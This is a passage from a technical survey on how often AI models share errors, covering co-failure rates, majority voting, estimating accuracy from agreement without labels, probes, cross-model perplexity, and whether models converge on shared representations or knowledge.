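Chen proves that no pairwise statistic can determine β for a group of three or more models. The proof uses two groups of three models, A, B and C, shown here on four equally common questions.

| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on half of the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as expected if errors were independent. The error correlation is therefore zero, and the formula gives three effective votes for either group. Yet the co-failure rate β is zero in the first group and 25 percent in the second. If these are yes-or-no questions, a majority vote is right on one of the four in the first group and on three in the second. A low co-failure rate therefore leaves room for improvement that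 a majority vote may not achieve.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6 percent of the questions (β). But models that were wrong on the same question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority vote scored 84.3 percent, lower than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

Chen measured β on several tests, using up to 67 models from 21 providers.

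| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | β, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| GPQA, four options | 52 | 130 | 0 | below 3% |
| GPQA, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

Chen tested whether pairwise correlations would have predicted the MATH-500 result by assuming that a single hidden difficulty affects all models and setting its strength to match the measured correlations. Under this assumption, all 67 models would fail on 2.1 percent of questions. A more flexible calculation that fits every pair separately predicts 2.3 percent. The observed rate is about 2.5 times the first prediction (90 percent interval 1.7 to 3.4). The prediction is exact for groups of two, and the gap widens as the group grows.

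The gap is only ten questions, since the predicted 2.1 percent corresponds to seven of the 330 and all 67 models failed 17. A faulty key or an answer that the grading program misread would count as a failure of all 67 models at once, and there is some evidence of such problems. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, drew 12 answers to each of the 500 questions from the model Qwen3-235B, and at least one was right on 98.6 percent of them, or all but seven. Qwen3-235B can therefore solve at least ten of Chen's 17 questions within 12 attempts, yet a version of that model was among the 67. Single attempts, length limits or strict grading could explain the difference. The 5.2 percent is better read as an upper estimate of the share of questions that no model can solve.

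The programming result is less vulnerable to faulty answer keys, because Chen kept only problems for which a known correct solution passed the grader, but it comes from only five problems. On GPQA, removing the answer options raised β from about zero to 12.7 percent, partly because models could no longer guess the right answer by luck. The four-option figure also comes from a much larger group, which lowers β by itself. The free-response figure varies from 3.8 to 24.1 percent with the strictness of the five AI judges that graded the answers.

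Even when the co-failure rate is small, combining models does not help if one model solves everything the others can. In the test by Chandra and colleagues, all five AI agents failed on one of the 50 problems, and one of them, Astra, solved the other 49, so no vote or router over the five could have beaten Astra.

### Where several models beat one

Much of the disagreement about panels comes from comparing them with different baselines. According to Kohli, a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller, varied models outperform single large judges, but compared the panels with the average judge. Kohli's own panel also beats its average member on MNLI, scoring 72.0 percent against 67.5 percent. Someone without labelled questions can't tell which member is best, and may reasonably prefer the panel.

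Liu reports larger gains on mathematics. Four models from different developers each answered a problem once, and Liu used their most common answer to choose among 12 answers from Qwen3-235B. The baseline was Qwen's own most common answer.

| Test | Qwen's own majority | Chosen by the panel | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
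| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

The gain on GPQA could be chance. Liu explains the difference by how wrong answers spread. If a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability s, then M models all give it with probability

P(all M are wrong) · s^M.

With s = 0.5 and four models, only one in 16 co-failures would produce a unanimous wrong answer. The measured share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer was 0.4 percent on MATH-500, 3.0 percent on GPQA and 14.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge with up to ten options. The last two figures may be unreliable because the accuracies behind them are suspiciously low. The panel, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered only 37 percent of GPQA questions correctly, while Chen's best model scored 84.6 percent on the same test.

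Chen's experiments suggest that combining different models helps when they are about equally good. Chen first tested all 455 possible trios from a group of 15 models of mixed quality on hard questions. A majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member, since two weaker models can outvote a strong one. Chen then took six models of similar accuracy and compared votes among three of them with votes among three answers from the best one. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers. Votes among different models were 2.7 points more accurate on average, and they were more accurate in all 60 ways of dividing the samples that Chen tried. On MATH-500, where the correlation between different models was 0.59, the advantage shrank to 2.0 points and was no longer statistically significant.

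## Estimating accuracy from agreement without labels

Measuring how often models share errors requires the correct answers, which developers rarely have for a model in use. They can still count how often several models agree, and under certain assumptions those counts are enough to calculate each model's error rate.

### From agreement rates to error rates

Suppose two classifiers answer yes-or-no questions with error rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

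a₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂.

Rearranging gives

(1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) = 2a₁₂ − 1.

One equation cannot determine two error rates, but a third classifier brings the total to three equations with three unknowns. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves a single error rate:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

If every pair agrees on 82 percent of questions, each bracket on the right is 0.64. Then 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8, and each classifier has an error rate of 10 percent. The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean an error rate of 90 percent, so we have to assume the classifiers do better than guessing. The formula also works when the error rates differ. If a₁₂, a₁₃ and a₂₃ are 86, 77 and 74 percent, the error rates are 5, 10 and 20 percent.

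The calculation fails if the classifiers share errors. Suppose each classifier is wrong on 20 percent of questions, and any two are both wrong on 11 percent.

| For each pair | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 71% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 18% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 11% |
| Agreement rate | 82% | 82% |
| Error rate of each classifier | 10% | 20% |

The agreement rates are identical, so the formula returns 10 percent in both cases. The error correlation in the right-hand column is 0.44, about as high as Kohli and Chen measured between language models.

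### Estimators built on independence

The best-known estimator of this kind comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Dawid and Skene. It handles any number of annotators and answers, and allows an annotator to make some mistakes more often than others:

1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate how often each annotator gives each answer for each true answer.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate how likely each possible true answer is.
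4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that the method assumes conditional independence, which language models violate when they share training data.

Later researchers solved the same problem in other ways. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use the covariances between pairs of classifiers' answers. Under independence, each covariance is also a product of two numbers, one for each classifier. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) used agreement rates. The follow-up by Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, added logical constraints, such as a rule that nothing can belong to two mutually exclusive classes, so that contradictions also reveal errors. Its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy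 on four data sets.

Agreement can also be useful without a formula. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested three language models on inferring people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The models were almost always more accurate in the settings where they agreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A researcher could use agreement to identify which populations are difficult for the models, but would still need labels to learn how accurate the models are.

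High agreement between models can overstate their accuracy. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models classified students' difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring. On the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but 0.52 to 0.60 with a consensus of human raters. That consensus is an imperfect standard, because the raters had agreed with each other less than the models did before they settled their differences. Even so, the models' labels would have looked much better judged by agreement alone than by comparison with people.

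### Two training runs of one network

Training the same network twice gives two slightly different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that two such networks disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with the labels. The table gives averages for image classifiers trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

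| What differs between the runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training examples | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The match between disagreement and error rate is surprising, because two networks that each have an error rate of 34 percent could disagree on anything from 0 to 68 percent of pictures. On yes-or-no questions, disagreement equals the error rate only if the networks share exactly half of their errors. The errors are therefore far from independent, and they overlap by a predictable amount.

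Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Imagine training the network very many times and recording what share of the runs gives each answer. This ensemble is calibrated if those shares are correct as probabilities. For example, among pictures that 70 percent of runs call a cat and 30 percent call a dog, 70 percent must really be cats. Two random runs disagree on such a picture with probability

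0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 percent.

A single run is wrong on 30 percent of the cats and 70 percent of the dogs, so its error rate is

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 percent.

The same calculation works for any other share, so the two rates also match on average over all pictures. If only half of these pictures were cats, the error rate would be 50 percent and the disagreement would still be 42 percent. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rates cannot exceed a certain measure of calibration error. Calibration is therefore enough to make the rates match, but they can also match without it. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example with four inputs in which agreement equals accuracy only because the errors happen to overlap in the right way.

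Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Average disagreement is the error rate that the ensemble predicts for itself. Checking that prediction on new data requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think one can probably assume calibration when the new data resemble the training data.

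Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included pictures on which the networks disagreed more, even for ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures. It was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds pictures from another source. But the actual gap between error and disagreement levelled off. The relationship between the two is therefore more robust than the theory that explains it, so disagreement is useful in practice for estimating error, but the estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate on a new data set.

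### Agreement when the data change

A model often has to work on data that differ from its training data, such as photographs taken in fog. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to estimate a model's accuracy on such data using labels for familiar data only. The method builds on an earlier observation by Miller and colleagues that when many models' accuracy on familiar data is plotted against their accuracy on changed data, the points often lie on a straight line once both axes are transformed by Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function.

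Baek and colleagues found that the agreement rates between pairs of neural networks then lie on almost the same line. Since agreement needs no labels, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on familiar data and on the changed data.
2. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(agreement on changed data) = a·Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b.
3. Put a network's accuracy on familiar data into the same formula to estimate its accuracy on the changed data.

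For CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, the agreement line has a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A network that is 95 percent accurate on clear pictures should therefore be about 88.3 percent accurate in fog. The line through the true accuracies gives 87.4 percent.

The next table compares a refined version of this method with using the agreement rate itself as the accuracy estimate. R² measures how well the agreement rates fit a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

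| Changed data | R² | Average error of the line method | Average error of plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs for CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.1 points | 6.0 points |
| New photographs for ImageNet | 0.993 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.226 | 5.5 | 6.8 |

The method worked less well on the last two data sets, but users can detect the poor fit without labels and treat it as a warning. In the experiments by Baek and colleagues, whenever agreement lay on a line, accuracy did too. They do not claim that this always holds, and the lines for agreement and accuracy did not match for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests.

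Later tests found cases where agreement does not match accuracy. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), agreement rises above accuracy when the training data contain a spurious correlation, such as a background that usually appears with one class. The models then rely on the same misleading clue, and the method overestimates their accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can cause models that do better on familiar data to do worse on changed data.

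Developers usually adapt large pretrained models with only a little further training, which can leave copies of the same model so similar that they agree too often. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that the lines matched reliably only when each copy started with a different random last layer. On altered CIFAR-10 pictures, the accuracy estimates had an average relative error of 15 percent when the copies started this way and 37 percent when only the order of the training examples differed.

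Some researchers have tried to derive upper bounds on the error instead of estimating it. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) compares three such bounds, which depend on how strongly another classifier can disagree with the model on the new data. On one set of new photographs, the true error was 9.3 percent and all three bounds were above it. At an attack rate of 50 percent, the true error rose to 35.7 percent and all three bounds were below it, the highest at 28.5 percent.

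### A guaranteed minimum of shared error

Gorbett and colleagues count shared contradictions, which avoids assumptions about how errors overlap. They give two language models pairs of complementary claims, of which exactly one is true, and each model judges each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor. It cannot exceed the rate of false agreement, where both models accept the false claim.

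Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim.

| Pairs | What the models do | What an observer without labels knows |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Both accept both claims | They share an error |
| 4 | Both accept the false claim, and at least one rejects the true claim | They might share an error, or the claim they both accept might be true |

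False agreement is 10 percent and the consistency floor is 6 percent. Any shared flips, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, are among the other four pairs. Without labels, no one can tell a shared flip from two correct answers.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better lower bound is possible without further assumptions. Whenever the models accept only one claim in common, their answers would be the same whether that claim were true or false. The same argument gives the upper bound, which is the share of pairs on which both models accept at least one common claim. If they do so on 90 of the 100 pairs, false agreement could be anywhere from 6 to 90 percent.

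The guarantee applies to the pairs tested, and requires that exactly one claim in each pair is true. Only one of the four data sets used for the floor has real logical negations, such as "larger than" and "smaller than". The others use templates, such as claims that the same film review is positive and that it is negative. A mixed review could violate the requirement, so a model that accepted both claims might not have made an error.

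### Results for 15 models

The study covers 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. For each claim, Gorbett and colleagues compared the model's probability of answering "yes" with the output of a probe. A probe is a simple classifier, trained here on labelled examples to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The models judged the claims without reasoning first.

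The table shows how much of the false agreement the floor detected. The middle column corrects for the models' tendency to say "yes" by making them accept as many claims as the probes do.

| Data set | Text answers | Text answers, corrected | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual statements | 98% | 78% | 77% |
| Questions about a passage | 74% | 33% | 5% |
| Whether one text implies another | 71% | 30% | 21% |
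| Film reviews | 85% | 45% | 34% |

The probes in the last column compare the average activity for true and false claims, and were trained on both claims of each pair. The high figures for uncorrected text answers are partly due to a bias that makes models give contradictory answers. For the probes, shared flips made up 73 percent of the false agreement on questions about a passage, so the floor missed nearly all of it.

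On the three harder data sets, with corrected text answers, 8 to 37 percent of the pairs on which two models accepted a common claim involved a false agreement. The floor on this rate was only 2 to 11 percent. The researchers also used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate an upper limit on false agreement. On film reviews with text answers, the true rate exceeded this limit for 51 of the 78 pairs of models. The method treats agreement on a false claim as a sign that the claim is true, so shared errors make the models look more accurate than they are.

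### Probes and different model families

Across all five data sets, replacing corrected text answers with probes lowered false agreement from 13.3 to 9.1 percent of false claims. In the formula for false agreement, the product of the two error rates fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percent, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 percent. The probes helped because they were more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples, while the text answers used none.

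Pairing models from different families made little difference:

| | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-based probes | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Probes fitted by logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so the choice of models matters much more than whether they belong to the same family. Choosing the pair with the lowest correlation can give worse results. On simple factual statements, the least correlated pair had a false agreement rate of 4.9 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for the best pair, because its models were less accurate.

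Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find the individual claims on which models share an error. They scored each attempt by AUROC, here the probability that a shared error ranks above a true claim that both models accept. A detector trained on labelled shared errors reached 0.82 with the average-based probes, but only 0.64 on data sets it had not been trained on. Another method ranks claims by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them. It needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes, and reached 0.71 with the average-based probes and 0.77 with the other probes.

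### One model's surprise at another's answer

A second model can also check an answer without producing its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a verifying model read the question and the first model's answer, and record the probability pₜ that it gives to each of the answer's T tokens. The cross-model perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ ln pₜ).

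If the answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10. If both have a probability of 0.5, it is 2. A high perplexity means that the verifier assigned a low probability to some or all of the answer's tokens, which may indicate an error. Reading an answer takes much less computation than writing one, especially when the answer is long.

The experiments used seven small models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the mean AUROC was 0.73, so a wrong answer was more surprising than a right one 73 percent of the time. The first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. The advantage was smaller on school mathematics (0.62 against 0.58). On trivia questions without a supporting text, the model's own uncertainty did slightly better (0.78 against 0.75).

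Having the verifier write its own answer and comparing the two answers can work much better than using perplexity. Among pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points, the comparison scored 0.90 on school mathematics, while perplexity scored 0.62. But on MMLU, the scores were 0.76 and 0.75.

The method fails when the verifier has the same knowledge gaps as the model it checks. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on trivia questions, AUROC fell to 0.42, which is worse than guessing, although Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B on MMLU, AUROC was 0.90. Gorbett and Jana needed labels to discover which pairs worked, because the perplexities alone do not show whether they rank the answers well.

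### What can be identified without labels

Agreement rates alone leave a wide range of possible error rates. For two models that agree on 82 percent of yes-or-no questions, the result depends on what one assumes:

| Assumption | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| Each question has one right answer | Between 9% and 91% |
| Errors are independent, and both models are equally accurate and better than guessing | 10% |
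| The models are two runs from a calibrated ensemble | 18% |
| Both models are wrong on 11% of questions | 20% |

The figures in the first row follow from counting alone. The models disagree on 18 percent of questions, and at least one is wrong on each, so their average error rate is at least 9 percent. If both were also wrong on every other question, the average would rise to 91 percent. Complementary claims can add a lower bound on false agreement, but they cannot rule out that the remaining agreement is also false. Any narrower estimate requires an assumption about how the models' errors overlap, and unlabelled answers cannot fully test it.

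A few labels can resolve much of this ambiguity if the developer uses them on questions where the models agree. About 1 percent of the shared answers are wrong if the models have independent errors of 10 percent, compared with 13 percent if they have errors of 20 percent and the overlap above. If 21 randomly chosen shared answers are all correct, the zero-failure bound rules out the second case with 95 percent confidence.

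## When agreement shows shared knowledge

If 21 randomly chosen answers that two models share all turn out to be correct, agreement is a good sign of correctness on questions of that kind. Whether it is a good sign on other questions depends on why the models agree. Two models can share outputs, errors, similar internal representations or knowledge, and sharing one of these does not guarantee sharing another.

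A representation is the list of numbers that a layer returns for an input. The tent networks h and k give the same correct output for every x from −2 to 2, but their representations differ. For both x = −2 and x = −1.5, all three of h's units return 0, so its later computation cannot distinguish the two inputs. The inner units of k return 0 and 2 for x = −2, and 0 and 1.5 for x = −1.5. Networks can also have the same representations but different outputs. Reversing the signs on h's last layer leaves its representations unchanged but makes it return −1 at the peak instead of 1.

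### What counts as knowledge

Here, a model knows an answer if the answer is true and the model would probably have given a different answer had the truth been different. A model that learned a mountain's height from a survey meets this condition, because a different height would have produced different survey results. A model that always picks option B doesn't meet it even when B is right, because it would have picked B whatever the truth was.

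The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a similar definition in 1981, but many philosophers reject it. Some hold that a person who knows something must be able to give reasons for it. Others object that, on Nozick's account, people can know that they have hands without knowing that they are not brains in vats, even though a brain in a vat has no hands. The definition is also of little use to anyone who denies that language models have beliefs.

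Under this definition, copying can pass knowledge on. If an encyclopedia copied the height from the survey and ten models copied it from the encyclopedia, all ten know the height. But their agreement is no better evidence than the encyclopedia alone.

### Telling the explanations apart

Agreement between models has at least five possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same answer.

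| Why the models agree | An observation that would support this explanation |
|---|---|
| Each learned the fact from good evidence | When the fact changes, models trained on later evidence give the new answer |
| They copied one source | They repeat mistakes that only this source makes |
| One model's training data included another's output | They share invented details or exact wording that no other source contains |
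| They share a habit, such as preferring an option position | The answer changes when someone shuffles the options or rewords the question |
| The question allows only one plausible answer | Models that never saw the relevant material give the same answer |

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared truths, because accurate sources agree even without copying. Mapmakers have added invented streets to their maps to detect copying. If such a street appears on a rival's map, the rival almost certainly copied it. A developer could similarly have a model occasionally state an invented fact that appears nowhere else, then check whether other models later repeat it. Without such a marker, the cause of a match is harder to establish. For example, the match between Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3 could come from shared data, shared weights or training on the same model's output.

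Models cannot have learned the answers to questions about events after their training ended, so how often they agree on such questions gives a rough idea of how much agreement to expect without knowledge. For example, five models might all name the same winner of a later election because they drew on the same polls or defaulted to the incumbent. The test does not work if the models can search the web, since they may all retrieve the same article.

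A developer can also change a fact in a document and ask the models about that fact. If their answers follow the document, the models respond to evidence they are shown, but this does not reveal where their stored answers came from. Rewording a question can show that the models' answers depend on its layout, as when Ding shuffled the options, but the models will usually repeat a falsehood they learned from many texts, even when the wording changes.

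### Agreement without a right answer

Some requests have no right answer, so matching responses to them cannot show shared knowledge of a right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 such requests from real users, such as requests for slogans, stories or ideas. They sampled 50 responses from every model to each of 100 requests. They compared the responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

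Different models' responses to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. The 50 most similar responses to a request came from an average of about eight of the 25 models. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on synthetic text as possible causes, but did not test them.

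Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are a weak baseline because any two sensible responses to one request share a topic and usually a style. They looked instead at pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The same-request pairs reported by Jiang and colleagues exceeded that level two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

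Of 750 responses from 15 newer models asked for metaphors about time, 80.5 percent compared it to a river, as did 90.2 percent of responses in data from the original study. But people have used this metaphor since antiquity and might choose it as often as models do. Nobody has collected a comparable set of human responses. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but did not use the results, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

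Some of the agreement depends on how people prompt the models. Across 12 topics, the most common idea made up 48 percent of the responses that had a clear main idea. Prompts that asked for something less obvious lowered this to about 35 percent. The same causes may affect models' answers to factual questions, where they would produce agreement whether or not the answer is true.

### Do dependent witnesses add evidence?

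Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about human experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) criticises the idea that a novice should settle a dispute by counting the experts on each side, on the principle that opinions that are not independent add no weight.

Bayes' theorem shows when this is right. Suppose model A gives an answer and model B then gives the same one. The odds that the answer is right are multiplied by

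P(B gives A's answer | A is right) / P(B gives A's answer | A is wrong).

If B always copies A, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same, as with the reader who buys several copies of one newspaper. But models can also be partly dependent. In the earlier example, two models are each 80 percent accurate and share some of their errors. B repeats A's answer 90 percent of the time when A is right and 36 percent of the time when A is wrong. The ratio is 2.5, so the odds rise from 4:1 to 10:1. With independent errors, the ratio would be 12.

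*When experts disagree* (2006) agrees with Goldman that counting opinions is often a bad idea, but argues that this is not always so, including for rumours. For example, an editor who gets every story from one news agency can still add evidence by leaving out stories that seem doubtful. If the editor prints 90 percent of the agency's true stories and 30 percent of its false ones, seeing a story in print triples the odds that it is true.

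Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* that the weight of experts' agreement depends on whether one should have expected them to reach the same conclusion. If their agreement was certain in advance, the shared belief of two or twenty experts is no stronger evidence than the belief of one. This applies even without copying, as when two identical calculators add up the same bill. The test is also useful for language models, because users rarely know which model copied which. But agreement that was very likely, rather than certain, can still be strong evidence. Two excellent models agree on nearly every question because both are nearly always right, and the second is still useful if it seldom repeats the first one's mistakes.

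### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Models may share internal representations as well as outputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different tasks, are converging on the same internal representation, a statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and texts correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either learn to represent the reality that produced them.

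Two networks may describe an input with different numbers of values, so one cannot compare the values directly. Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network treats as similar:

1. Take a set of pictures with captions. Give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model.
2. For each picture, find the ten others whose representations are closest to it.
3. Do the same for its caption.
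4. Count how many of the ten are the same in both lists, divide by ten, and average over all pairs.

If the lists for a picture of a lighthouse and its caption share two entries, that pair scores 0.2. Identical lists would score 1, and unrelated models would score about 0.01 with 1,024 pairs.

Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text were also more similar to vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations work well for many tasks, that larger models are more likely to find the best one, and that training favours simple solutions. The highest similarity between language and vision models was only 0.16, and they leave open whether that is a lot or a little.

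They also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Some models learn by predicting which observations occur close together. With enough data, such a model's similarity between observations a and b becomes

log [P(a and b occur together) / (P(a)·P(b))] + a constant.

In this world, two pictures occur together as often as their descriptions do, so image models and language models learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out much of a picture, and Huh and colleagues question whether any picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech. They found that more detailed captions made the models more similar.

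### Tests of the hypothesis since 2025

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) supports a strong version of the hypothesis for text. Its method learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both. The researchers used it to recover information about diseases from embeddings of patient records, without access to the model that produced them.

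Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that size alone can make models look similar. Some measures give unrelated representations a higher score when they contain more numbers. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs that could match well by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged with the pictures, then checked how high the scores rose.

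After this correction, the correlation between language ability and a measure that compares all distances fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while its correlation with the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but it found little evidence that they agree on the distances.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question how much even shared neighbours show. Among 1,024 pictures, two models may match a picture to the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, a vision model might match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make. When the researchers searched 15 million pictures, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision models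 or two language models was still between 0.35 and 0.62.

The overlap between vision and language models stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 percent of pictures instead of the nearest ten. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Among recent language models, similarity to the vision model also no longer rose with reasoning test scores at the rate the earlier trend predicted.

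Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies conflict partly because they require different degrees of similarity. For example, stretching large distances more than small ones can lower a distance-based score without changing any neighbours. They also found that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, this correction changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend across language models kept its direction, so they consider it open whether models converge on the same distances.

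It is also unclear what the models would be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on its end point. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its supporters specify what counts as the same representation. A very permissive standard makes the claim almost empty. For example, a linear formula can usually turn one model's representations into any others if each representation contains more numbers than the test has inputs.

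### Why similar representations do not make answers true

Even identical representations would not show that a model's answers are true. Reversing the signs in h's last layer gives a network that represents every input exactly as h does but is wrong wherever h is not zero. Similarly, two language models could match in how they represent a claim and how they represent its negation, while one accepts the claim and the other accepts the negation.

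Models can also converge on the statistics of their data without converging on the truth. The formula for similarity depends on how often things occur together, and a popular falsehood makes the things it mentions occur together often. Huh and colleagues hope that larger models will make fewer false statements if their training data are complete and varied enough. But they expect the models' biases to reflect those of the data more accurately, not to disappear.

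Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a more basic problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a model sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could mean "dog" and be wrong about the horse, or it could mean "dog or badly lit horse" and be right both times. A second model with a matching state does not help decide between these readings, because it reacts to the same pictures. Landau and Keren suggest studying how the rest of the model uses the state and whether this helps it succeed at a task. Reading answers from internal activity does not remove shared errors either. When Gorbett and colleagues tested probes that do this, the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' text.

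### A misconception that every model repeats

Suppose every available model outputs the false claim, repeated in many books, that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. The models' answers match, their representations of the Wall may match too, and rewording the question probably doesn't change the answers. Each model may even have been trained on thousands of pages that support the claim. These pages are poor evidence because their authors mostly copied one another and would have written the same thing whether or not the Wall was visible.

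A calculation can expose the error. The Wall is at most about ten metres wide, and the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. From there, the Wall would look as thin as a hair 0.1 millimetres wide seen from 3.8 kilometres. A tester can ask the models for the width, the distance, and whether anyone could see such a hair. If they answer these questions correctly but still say that the Wall is visible, that claim contradicts their other answers, and the calculation shows that the claim is wrong.

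Now suppose all the models answer that the Wall is not visible. They probably copied this too, but the correction goes back to people who did the calculation or looked at the Earth from space, and who would have reported otherwise if the Wall had been visible. The models therefore know the answer in the sense used here, although ten of them may provide little more evidence than one.

### A theorem with several proofs

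Suppose instead that three models all say that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and that each gives a different proof:

- A square of side k − 1 becomes a square of side k if one adds an L-shaped strip of 2k − 1 unit squares. Starting from nothing, n strips make a square of side n.
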